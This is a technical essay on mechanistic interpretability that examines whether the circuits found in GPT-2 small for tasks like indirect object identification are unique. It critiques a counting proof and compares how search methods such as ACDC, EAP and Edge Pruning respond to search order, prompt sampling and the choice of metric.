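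If this is correct, the trained weights can do the task using only the three-edge circuit when everything else is switched off, but GPT-2 small doesn't answer the question that way. The larger sheaves may or may not use the head in the same way as the three-edge circuit. All 20 penalised sheaves contain the three edges, and removing these edges lowers their average accuracy to 52.3%. This drop doesn't show how they use the head, because removing e₁ also cuts the first MLP block off from the input, and many other paths in a sparse circuit may run through that block.

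Yu and colleagues also found that DiscoGP's IOI circuit contained more heads in the lower layers than the circuit of Wang and colleagues, and left out many of the known heads in the middle and upper layers. This is another sign that the sheaves work differently from the older circuit. Yu and colleagues infer that the older circuit lacks essential parts, but it is equally plausible that zeroing the rest of the network favours a different way of doing the task.

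### Backups or parallel mechanisms

Chen and colleagues say their sheaves differ from backup heads because the sheaves are already active in normal operation. They add that intervening on each sheaf shows that it has a causal effect.

The failing complements give this argument some support. If B were a backup for A, the model should recover from the loss of A, and it doesn't. But the same result is a problem for two parallel mechanisms, because if B were already doing the task by itself alongside A, the model should still be able to answer without A.

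The components' activity in normal operation is also weaker evidence than it seems. Head 10.7 is active when GPT-2 small completes an IOI prompt, but it lowers the logit of the correct name. Showing that the full model uses a sheaf would require showing that the sheaf's components do the same things in the full model as they do in isolation.

### What masks can find in random networks

Choosing which parts of a network to keep is a way of training it. There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's edges, and IOI requires only a choice between two names. With so many possible circuits and such a simple task, a search might find a circuit that performs the task but that the full model doesn't use.

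The lottery ticket hypothesis is the idea that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that can be trained by themselves to match the whole network. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) tested subnetworks of image classifiers without training their weights. An untrained network recognises handwritten digits with 10% accuracy, the rate expected by chance. Setting some of its weights to zero and leaving the rest at their random initial values raised accuracy to 80%. The weights kept were those that had grown large in a separate training run without changing sign.

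The same line of work also learned masks directly, using a sigmoid to give each weight a probability, much as DiscoGP does for edges. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that this earlier method reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. That paper then matched the performance of a trained dense network by masking random weights. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes a result on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, in which part of a random 50-layer network matched a smaller 34-layer network trained in the usual way.

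These were scores on unseen images, so good performance on new prompts doesn't answer the objection either. But the analogy is limited, because the image studies switched millions of separate weights on and off, whereas Chen and colleagues had far less freedom, with 32,491 edges each carrying a component's whole output. The three-edge circuit leaves even less freedom, and it relies on a suppression mechanism that McDougall and colleagues found in the trained weights by other means. A GPT-2 with random weights would be unlikely to contain a head that does this.

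The direct control would be to randomise the weights of GPT-2 small, run the same search and measure how accurate a sheaf of about 1,000 edges can become. Chen and colleagues do not report this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. An effect can be large compared with chance and still be no larger than the same method finds in a randomised network, so 50% may be the wrong baseline for a sheaf with 100% accuracy.

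Circuit research has run this kind of control in toy models. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the exhaustive searches of Méloux and colleagues also found many incompatible explanations in random networks. In larger models, recent controls have tested related questions:

- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) randomised three language models of four to seven billion parameters and repeated its search for interpretable features. Of 175 candidate features, none passed in two of the models and 11 passed in the third. This is encouraging, but it concerns single features and involves no trained mask.
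- *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) trained masks on a vision transformer and compared each with a shuffled copy that kept the same number of nodes at each location. This can show that the choice of nodes matters, but not whether a mask could do as well with random weights.
- *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared trained masks with circuits chosen by attribution scores, which estimate each node's importance. The masks gave much smaller circuits at every level of performance. That could mean that they identify the mechanism more precisely, or that they are better at building a new one.

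The last of these also found that pruned models were often badly calibrated, meaning their probabilities no longer matched how often they were right. The researchers fitted a correction to the final logits before measuring performance. A pruned circuit can therefore do a task well while its output differs noticeably from the full model's.

The concern also applies beyond GPT-2, since researchers now use DiscoGP on other kinds of model. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies it to speech models with the same three aims of fidelity, completeness and sparsity. The paper also traces research on weight circuits back to the lottery ticket hypothesis.

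Full randomisation is a blunt control because it destroys everything the model has learned, including the difference between a name and a verb. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising one block at a time or using partly trained checkpoints. For IOI, the most informative control might be a checkpoint from before the model learns the task. If a mask could extract an accurate sheaf from that checkpoint, the search would have supplied the ability. If it could not, the sheaves would depend on something the model learned later, though this might still be a part such as head 10.7, which the full model uses for another purpose.

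## The counting argument that low-overlap circuits must exist

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect circuits that share few edges. They argue that a large network contains so many possible circuits that some very different ones must have almost the same effect on its answers. If they are right, low-overlap circuits must exist for any task, which explains why their search found them.

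### The steps of the argument

The proof describes each component by its effects. Suppose we record m outputs, such as the logits of the possible answers, on each of N test prompts. We estimate component e's effect on each output from how that output changes when we turn e down slightly. These effects form a vector sₑ of D = N × m numbers. With 20 prompts and one logit difference per prompt, D is 20.

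The proof then assumes that effects add up, meaning that a circuit's outputs equal a fixed baseline plus S, with an error of at most η in each output. Here S is the sum of the vectors sₑ of the components the circuit keeps.

Next comes the counting. Out of E components, there are C(E, s) ways to choose a circuit of exactly s. If no component changes any output by more than B, each of the D numbers in S lies between −sB and sB. Dividing this range into intervals of width δ sorts the circuits into at most

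K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

cells. If C(E, s) > K, there are more circuits than cells, so at least two circuits must share a cell. This is the pigeonhole principle. The sums of those two circuits differ by at most δ in every one of the D numbers, which Chen and colleagues call a collision.

The colliding circuits might still be nearly identical, so another count is needed to separate them. Two circuits of size s that share t components have an IoU of t/(2s − t). To keep the IoU at or below τ, they can share at most t* = ⌊2τs/(1 + τ)⌋ components. The number of circuits that share more than this with a given circuit is

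V = Σ C(s, t) · C(E − s, s − t), summed from t = t* + 1 to s

If a cell holds more than 1 + V circuits, they can't all overlap heavily with any one of them, so the cell contains a low-overlap pair. At least one cell holds the average number of circuits or more, so it is enough that

C(E, s)/K > 1 + V

The last step shows when similar outputs guarantee the same top answer. Suppose that on every prompt, the full model's top answer scores at least γ higher than the second-highest answer, and a circuit's outputs all stay within ρ of the full model's. The top answer's score can fall by at most ρ and any other answer's score can rise by at most ρ, so the top answer can't change if ρ < γ/2.

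### The numbers for GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues don't check the counting condition for any actual model. Their proof calls the components edges, but it switches whole heads and MLP blocks on and off. GPT-2 small has 13 of these in each of its 12 layers, so E is 156. (*Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) counts 158 nodes in the same model, because it includes the input and the output.)

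With E = 156 components, the number of circuits is largest when s = 78, at about 5.8 × 10⁴⁵. If we set the resolution δ equal to B, the largest effect of any one component, there are 157ᴰ cells, so circuits outnumber cells only when D is at most 20. Other circuit sizes raise this limit to 21 at best.

The experiments used finer units. With 32,500 edges and circuits of 1,000 edges, there are about 10¹⁹³⁷ circuits and 2,001ᴰ cells, and the limit is 586. The choice of resolution changes these limits fairly little:

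| Resolution δ | Largest D, 78 of 156 components | Largest D, 1,000 of 32,500 edges |
|---|---|---|
| 10B | 37 | 841 |
| B | 20 | 586 |
| B/10 | 14 | 450 |

The margin step also requires δ + η < γ/2, which limits the resolution. The coarsest row therefore applies only if the smallest margin across prompts is more than 20 times the largest effect of a single component, which is unlikely in practice.

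Real test sets are mostly larger than this. Yu and colleagues generated 1,280 IOI prompts for each evaluation, and *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* used 1,000. Bhaskar and colleagues tested circuits on 36,084 IOI prompts and on 12,240 prompts in which the model must complete a year with a later one. They also used two small test sets, one of 378 prompts about pronouns and one of 50 IOI prompts from a single template. With δ = B and one number per prompt, the count for whole components covers none of these test sets, and the count for edges covers only the two small ones. If we record two logits per prompt, the count for edges no longer covers the pronoun set. If we record the logits of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, which is how the proof defines the margin, even a single prompt is far too much for either count.

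The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of prompts because D is the exponent in K, although Chen and colleagues write that it grows only polynomially in D.

The counting condition is much harder to meet when circuits must have low overlap. V divided by C(E, s) is the chance that a randomly chosen circuit overlaps too much with a given one, and K must be smaller than roughly one over that chance. For circuits of 1,000 edges and an IoU of at most 4.1%, the figure for the two IOI sheaves, the chance is about 1 in 4 × 10¹³, so at δ = B the condition holds only up to D = 4. For circuits of 78 out of 156 components, it can't hold even for a single number, because two random halves of a network have an IoU of about one third.

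Such a pair may still exist when the condition fails. The bound is pessimistic, because components probably have similar effects on prompts from the same template, and because most sums fall well inside the range from −sB to sB. But the proof uses neither property, so it doesn't guarantee a pair for test sets of the usual size.

A simpler count covers more prompts and needs neither additivity nor margins. If we record only whether a circuit gets each prompt right, N prompts have 2ᴺ possible patterns of right and wrong. For N up to about 6,400, there are more circuits of 1,000 edges than patterns, so two of these circuits must be right and wrong on exactly the same prompts of a 1,280-prompt test. If the two circuits must also have an IoU of at most 4.1%, the count guarantees such a pair only for up to 45 prompts. It doesn't show that the two circuits perform well.

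### Two circuits can agree and both be wrong

The original proof has the same gap. Two circuits that share a cell are close to each other, but faithfulness requires each to be close to the full model.

In the five-head network, the circuits {b, d} and {c, e} share no heads and collide exactly, since both score 3 + 2 = 5, but both fail at a threshold of 7.

Chen and colleagues correctly derive that the outputs of their two circuits differ by at most δ + 2η. They then state that each circuit is within δ + η of the full model. This doesn't follow, because the pigeonhole step shows only that some cell is crowded, and the faithful circuits may be in a different cell.

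Elsewhere the proof assumes the missing closeness through its margin assumption, under which any pruned version of the model has outputs within δ of the full model's. Taken literally, this makes every circuit faithful, including the empty one, and leaves the counting argument with nothing to prove. The experiments also contradict the assumption, since the complement of sheaf A keeps 96% of the model's edges but fails at IOI.

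The formula for a circuit's outputs obscures the problem because it adds the effects of the components the circuit keeps to the full model's outputs. A circuit that keeps every component is the full model, so the effects of all the components would have to sum to zero. The natural correction is to subtract the effects of the removed components from the full model's outputs instead. This leaves the difference between two circuits' outputs unchanged, so the collision step still works. It also shows that a circuit is close to the full model only if the effects of the components it removes nearly cancel on every prompt.

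One premise of the theorem is that two low-overlap sets with matching effects exist, which the counting steps are meant to show. Chen and colleagues prove something closer to "if two such sets exist and both stay near the full model, both are faithful", which is true but much weaker than their claim that low-overlap circuits must exist.

### Where effects stop adding up

Some evidence supports additivity when the change to the model is small. Effects were almost perfectly additive in the capital-city study by Yavuz, and in the two-step questions a scaled sum of single effects still accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. But isolating a circuit of 1,000 edges means removing 97% of GPT-2 small's edges, and estimates made by turning edges down slightly in the intact model are least reliable for changes that large.

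Edges that form a chain can't have additive effects. In the three-edge IOI circuit, the three edges together do the task, but any two alone achieve nothing. If the effects were additive, each pair would sum to zero, which is possible only if every edge has zero effect, and then all three together would achieve nothing either. The proof avoids this case by treating each head or block as one addition to the residual stream, but a later head still takes the outputs of earlier ones as input.

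The proof also leaves out the rescaling of the residual stream, although this is one of the causes of self-repair.

### Hitting a target instead of colliding

Repairing the argument would require showing that many different circuits come close to one particular target, the full model's answers. Mathematicians study this as the random subset sum problem, which asks how many random numbers are needed for some subset to add up to a given target.

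A single output needs very few random values, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) illustrates this by drawing random integers between −M and M and checking whether some of them sum to exactly 42. Its theory predicts that a solution almost always exists once the number of integers exceeds a constant times log(M + 1). *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and Giambartolomei, 2024) proves a nearly tight bound for subsets of a fixed size, which is the relevant case for circuits with a set number of edges.

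Matching many outputs at once is harder. In *On the Multidimensional Random Subset Sum Problem*, Becchetti, da Cunha and colleagues (2022) consider random vectors with d coordinates and a permitted error of ε. Reaching every target in a fixed region takes at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) vectors, and the paper proves that about d³ are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one given target, about d² vectors give a reasonable chance of success. If we ignore all constants and logarithms, 32,500 edges would be enough for about 180 outputs when there is a single target, or about 32 when every target in the region must be reachable.

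Their proof has to account for subsets that share many vectors, which the pigeonhole argument does not. Such subsets have related sums, so a large expected number of successes could come from only a few draws of the vectors. Becchetti and colleagues therefore consider only families of subsets with small overlaps and show that these families are still exponentially large, which is the kind of result a theorem about low-overlap circuits needs.

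However, these results assume independent random vectors, and the effects of trained edges are neither random nor independent. Researchers use the one-dimensional version to prove that a large network with random weights contains subnetworks that approximate any given smaller network. A repaired theorem of this type would also apply to untrained networks, so we would learn little from the circuits it guarantees about what a trained model has learned.

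### What additive effects and slack do imply

The counting argument for low overlap is sound if we apply it directly to faithful circuits, which requires no assumption about additivity. If more than about 1 in 4 × 10¹³ of all 1,000-edge circuits were faithful, at least two of them would have to have an IoU of 4.1% or less.

However, such a pair does not necessarily contain two mechanisms, because the theorem does not require the circuits to be minimal. About 1 in 34,000 circuits of this size includes all three edges of the small IOI circuit. If extra edges never hurt performance, all of these circuits would do the task about as well as the three edges alone, and the condition would hold by a wide margin. The low-overlap pair could then be the same mechanism with different extra edges.

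The link between additive effects and multiple circuits also holds beyond the five-head network. If effects add up, a circuit keeps the right answer on a prompt as long as the removed components together lower the margin by less than its full size. This gives one inequality per prompt. When a circuit satisfies all of them with some slack, we can swap some of its components for others with similar effects and get another sufficient circuit. The five-head network has only one prompt, so it has only one inequality.

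Adding requirements can then only reduce the number of sufficient circuits, but the number of minimal ones can still rise, as it did in the five-head network when the threshold went from 7 to 8.

In the formula for K, the resolution δ affects the limits only through a logarithm. Making it 100 times finer lowers the limit for edges from 841 to 450 prompts, about as much as recording twice as many outputs per prompt would. A metric that tracks many outputs should therefore leave less choice of circuit than one that tracks a single output very precisely, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs do agree more when the circuit must match the full distribution. Bhaskar and colleagues compare the circuit's predictions with the model's over the whole vocabulary. Yu and colleagues reject this because they think a circuit should have to preserve only its own task, but their narrower test allows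 more alternative circuits.

Extra prompts help only if the model's output on them depends on the components differently. Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" in the same template probably adds an inequality that nearly repeats an old one, whereas a different sentence structure can add a new constraint. That may be why the search by Chen and colleagues, with the three edges banned, succeeded only on one type of template at a time. It is also consistent with Yavuz finding many sets for single questions and He and colleagues finding one smallest set across thousands of prompts, though those two studies differ in other ways.

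Confident answers had fewer alternatives among Yavuz's flipping sets, but they should have more circuits that preserve them, because a large margin allows more components to be removed without changing the answer. Testing this would require counting the sets that preserve each of Yavuz's answers when everything else is ablated.

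## How search order and sampling noise change the circuit found

A search method returns one circuit even when the network contains many sufficient ones. Which one it returns depends partly on things unrelated to the behaviour, such as the order in which it tests edges and which prompts were sampled.

### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output to the input. At each component it tries the incoming edges in turn:

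1. Apply resample ablation to the edge.
2. Measure how far the reduced network's predictions are from the full model's, using KL divergence averaged over the prompts.
3. If the divergence rose by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge ablated for good. Otherwise restore it and keep it in the circuit.

ACDC tries each edge once and never revisits a decision, so the order can decide which minimal set remains, as it did in the five-head network. A network of four components, two of them redundant, also shows the effect of τ. It scores 6 points if a or b is present (having both adds nothing), 2 more if c is present and 1 more if d is, so the intact network scores 9. A search tries each component once and removes it if that costs less than τ points:

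| τ | Result if a comes before b | Result if b comes before a | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | {b, c, d} | {a, c, d} | 9 |
| 1.5 | {b, c} | {a, c} | 8 |
| 2.5 | {b} | {a} | 6 |

The search order determines whether a or b is kept, and the threshold determines how many components remain. The two results in each row are different minimal sets for the score shown.

In the last row the score fell by 3 points although τ was 2.5, because the search compares each removal with the network just before it. The threshold limits only the loss per step, so small losses can add up over thousands of edges. Removing edges this way can also leave useless ones in the circuit. If each input to a head matters only a little, ACDC may remove all the inputs one after another, but it will still keep the edge from that head to the output because it tested that edge earlier, when the head was working.

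Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads was enough on its own. ACDC removed whichever head it tried first and kept the other. In most of their experiments, it went from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. With this order, if two heads in the same layer are interchangeable inputs to a component, the lower-numbered one survives. But the numbering is arbitrary, since heads in a layer work in parallel. Renumbering them would leave the network's computation unchanged but could still change the circuit that ACDC finds.

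The order affected results in practice too. On induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits when they went through the heads from lowest-numbered to highest.

### Changing only the order of the heads

Chen and colleagues tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small by varying the order in which ACDC tried the heads within each layer. With resample ablation and τ fixed at 0.00398, the circuits had 353 edges on average and chose the right name 90.75% of the time. All of them shared 174 edges, and 608 edges appeared in at least one. (The circuits varied even more under zero ablation.)

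About half of a typical circuit stayed the same regardless of search order. The other half, about 179 edges, came from a pool of 434 edges (1.3% of the network's total). On average, each edge in this pool appeared in about 41% of the circuits, so changing the order mostly affected which of these edges were included.

If only the order changed, sampling noise can't explain these differences. Some of the 434 edges may be interchangeable, like a and b. Others may have effects so close to τ that whether ACDC keeps them depends on what it has already removed, and these edges may contribute little to the circuit. The edge counts alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

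### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC has to run the network over the prompts again for every edge it tries, which is slow for large models. Attribution methods instead estimate the effect of every edge at once and keep the edges with the largest estimates. Hanna and colleagues describe the basic method, edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the edge from component u to component v as

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

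Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the ordinary and corrupted prompts. The gradient ∇ᵥL measures how quickly the loss L changes with the input to v, so the score is a linear estimate of how much ablating the edge would change the loss. Scoring all the edges on a prompt takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The single-gradient estimate fails where the loss is flat at the ordinary input but changes further away. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG (integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and ordinary inputs. They found that five points were enough.

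In the four-component network, a and b are redundant, so a small change to either makes no difference when both are present. EAP therefore gives each a score of 0, while c gets 2 and d gets 1. Keeping the two highest-scoring components gives {c, d}, which earns only 3 of the 9 points. For EAP-IG, suppose that a and b grow evenly from zero to full strength along the path, and that they earn their full 6 points once their strengths add up to one full component. Each then matters for half the path and gets a score of 3. The two highest-scoring components are now {a, b}, which earns 6 points, although {a, c} would earn 8.

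If only one component may stay, EAP-IG scores a and b equally, so the slightest noise decides which one is kept. Near-ties are a more general problem because any cut-off separates edges with almost equal scores. Suppose an edge's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation as large as its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts still leaves a standard error of 10% of that mean. If many edges have scores within 10% of the cut-off, a new sample of prompts can easily change which of them are kept.

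Leaving out one edge can also cause many others to be deleted. After selecting edges, Hanna and colleagues delete any that no longer connect to both the input and the output. On subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, this step deleted every edge in EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. The other methods avoided this because they gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

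### Repeating the search on resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, three of the four researchers who counted circuits in XOR networks, report the most detailed measurements of this instability in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026). They treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, which should come with a measure of uncertainty.

They began with the scores of single edges in GPT-2 small. Even when they measured each edge's effect exactly, by ablating it, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, which approximates the effect, it often exceeded the mean. The variation in the exact effects comes from the model and the prompts, and the approximation adds more.

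They then repeated the whole search with EAP-IG after changing the prompts in three ways. They resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, generated new prompts for the same task, and paraphrased the prompts. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

They measure structural stability by the average Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits. They also report the circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's) and its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

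| Task and model | Overlap, resampled | Overlap, fresh prompts | Overlap, paraphrased | Error, resampled | Error, fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
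| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The average overlap was 0.56 with resampled prompts, 0.79 with fresh ones and 0.80 with paraphrases. The paraphrase average leaves out subject-verb agreement. On the five rows with all three results, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, in the same order.

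Resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones, which seems odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes of wording, while the particular edges depend on the sample. They also conclude from the high errors under resampling that the circuits generalise badly to small changes in the data. But on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the same method had an error of 0.65 with fixed data and 0.66 with resampled prompts, so resampling didn't cause the high error. The original prompts may have produced worse circuits than the new ones, which would make the three kinds of change hard to compare.

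The high errors also weaken the low overlaps as evidence of non-uniqueness. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of the prompts isn't sufficient by any reasonable standard, so two such circuits are not alternative explanations. The perfect overlap in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement is not very informative either, because that circuit has only one edge.

### Changing the settings of the search

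Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed how they scored the edges. For each task they compared seven circuits with the median one, which has an overlap of 1.00 with itself. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

| Method | Greater-Than: edges, overlap | IOI: edges, overlap | Agreement: edges, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 23, 0.42 | 3, 0.29 | 18, 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 16, 0.57 | 7, 0.18 | 25, 1.00 |
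| EAP-IG, median score over prompts | 10, 0.09 | 6, 1.00 | 21, 0.84 |
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 17, 0.10 | 12, 0.13 | 24, 0.53 |
| Gradients at the two end points only | 16, 0.42 | 9, 0.07 | 16, 0.58 |
| EAP-IG, mean ablation | 28, 1.00 | 7, 0.18 | 24, 0.96 |
| EAP-IG, mean ablation by position | 33, 0.30 | 6, 1.00 | 22, 0.81 |

On Greater-Than, circuits of 10 and 28 edges share three edges, an overlap of 0.09. On IOI, circuits of six and nine edges share one, an overlap of 0.07.

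The first five methods all ablate edges using corrupted prompts. On IOI, their circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, yet all five had the same error, 0.69, and the same KL divergence to two digits. On Greater-Than, they all had an error of 0.20 and again the same divergence. This could happen if none of the circuits had much effect, so that the network behaved almost as if every edge had been ablated. Scoring an empty circuit would test this. If it had the same error, the low overlaps would only show that the methods chose different edges of little importance.

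Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small and compared the 330 resulting circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 231 appeared in at least a tenth of them. No edge appeared in every circuit. The most common one, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. As in the head-order test, the searches differed mostly in which edges they selected from a small part of the network.

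When Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the token vectors, changing the amount of noise also changed the circuits they found. The overlap between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2.

### What to report with a circuit

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets, then reporting the average overlap and the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size reach this level if they share 89% of their edges. The threshold is strict for very small circuits, since two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of 0.75. Only the single-edge circuit met the threshold in the resampling experiment.

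They also recommend justifying the search settings, checking how much the circuit changes under other settings, and varying the corruption strength. A mechanism that appears only under particular settings may still be real, but readers need to know that it depends on those settings.

### Noise, superfluous edges and real alternatives

Two searches can return different circuits because their scores are noisy, because the circuits contain edges they don't need, or because the network really has more than one minimal circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured instability, which is consistent with non-uniqueness but doesn't prove it. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes fell into separate clusters. A search that switched between distinct circuits would produce such clusters, but a few borderline edges could also produce them.

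More data or better scores can identify which differences between circuits are noise. Differences due to sampling should shrink as the number of prompts grows, since the standard error of an average halves when that number quadruples. Circuits that are real alternatives to each other can persist however many prompts are used.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) improved the scores instead. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient along the path. Their method, CEAP, weights the gradient at each step by how much the edge's value changes during that step. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their true effects, while EAP-IG can rank a weaker branch above a stronger one.

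A comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG used four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, drawn from about 10,000, and kept different sentence templates separate. In two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits from different samples overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Some of EAP-IG's instability therefore comes from how it estimates scores. Circuits for different templates still differed under CEAP's better scoring.

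To find out whether two circuits A and B differ only in superfluous edges, we can run A, B and their shared edges separately on new prompts, with the same metric, threshold and ablation:

- If A or B fails, it isn't sufficient, and the difference between them is no evidence of an alternative.
- If A, B and the shared edges all pass, the shared edges are enough and the others are superfluous at that threshold.
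- If A and B pass but the shared edges fail, a monotone network must have at least two minimal circuits. A minimal circuit contained in both A and B would consist only of shared edges, so the shared edges would have passed.

In the four-component network with a required score of 8, {a, b, c} and {a, c} share {a, c}, which passes, so b is superfluous. But {a, c} and {b, c} share only c, which scores 2, so they are real alternatives. This test works no matter how noisy the search was, because it directly measures whether the shared components are sufficient.

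By this test, at a threshold of 90%, the 20 penalised IOI sheaves of Chen and colleagues differ only in superfluous edges. The equivalent test for the head-order circuits is to run the 174 shared edges alone.

In a network that isn't monotone, such as GPT-2 small, the shared edges might fail only because some of them hurt performance. Researchers would then have to trim A and B until no smaller subset of either works. They should try the shared edges in the same order in both, so that the order alone doesn't create a difference.

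## How the metric and the ablation method select the circuit

Even without noise, the result of a search depends on the metric and the ablation method. Changing either can change which component sets are sufficient, and therefore which circuits the search could find.

### What each metric requires

Let p(y) be the probability that the full model gives to token y on some prompt, and q(y) the probability that the circuit gives it. Researchers mostly use three metrics, listed here from the loosest to the strictest:

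- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit chooses the right answer. On IOI, Chen and colleagues require only that q(Mary) is greater than q(John), which is one inequality per prompt.
- The logit difference equals log q(Mary) − log q(John). Requiring it to match the full model's value fixes one number per prompt.
- KL divergence is Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), summed over the whole vocabulary and averaged over prompts. It is zero only if every probability matches. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that fixes 50,256 numbers per prompt.

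An invented prompt with only four possible next tokens shows the difference:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "them" | Prefers "Mary" to "John" | Logit difference | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | yes | 1.79 | 0 |
| Circuit 1 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.12 | yes | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| Circuit 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.90 | yes | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Circuit 3 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.10 | yes | 0.06 | 0.18 |

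All three circuits have the same accuracy. Circuits 1 and 2 also have the same logit difference, although circuit 2 would nearly always output "them". A stricter accuracy metric would detect this. In their copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues count an answer as right only if it scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

The order of the metrics holds for exact agreement, but it can fail when a threshold allows some error. Circuit 3 has lost almost all of its preference for "Mary", yet its KL is far lower than circuit 2's. KL also weights each token by the full model's probability, so changes among low-probability tokens barely affect it. Reporting two metrics guards against both problems. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), for example, measures accuracy among a fixed set of answers and adds KL because accuracy alone can't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's output.

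Selecting for accuracy or logit difference can also favour circuits that outperform the model they are supposed to explain. Leaving out the negative name movers increases the logit difference on IOI but moves the output away from the full model's. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence partly because a search can over-optimise a task metric in this way. Hanna and colleagues keep the logit difference on IOI but select edges by the absolute value of their scores, so that edges that strongly harm performance stay in the circuit.

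Some searches can't use KL divergence. EAP takes its gradient on the ordinary prompt with nothing ablated, where the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so every edge would score zero. EAP-IG avoids this by taking gradients at blends of the two prompts.

The choice of loss can affect which search method looks best. On IOI, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits based on exact ablation effects quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. This gap appeared only when the loss was the logit difference, not when it was KL.

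### The same search with two losses

Chen and colleagues tested the metric's effect on uniqueness most directly. They used Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning, which learns a switch for every edge, much as DiscoGP does. A switched-off edge carries the value it has on a corrupted prompt instead of zero.

The search ran from different random seeds with two losses, the method's original KL loss and DiscoGP's task loss, which rewards only a high probability for the answer.

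| Task and loss | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Average size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, task loss | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI, KL | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring, task loss | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring, KL | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

On IOI, the least similar circuits overlapped about five times as much with KL as with the task loss, and on Docstring about three times as much. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but random sets as large as the KL circuits would have an overlap of only about 0.01 on IOI and 0.05 on Docstring, so size explains little of the increase. On Docstring, Edge Pruning with the task loss produced as low an overlap as DiscoGP (0.110), even though only DiscoGP explicitly penalized shared edges.

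One reading is that KL rules out circuits that only appear to be valid alternatives. The task loss ignores how a circuit divides the remaining probability among other tokens, so circuits that are poor copies of the model can pass. On this view, many of the differences between runs arose because the task loss was too easy to satisfy.

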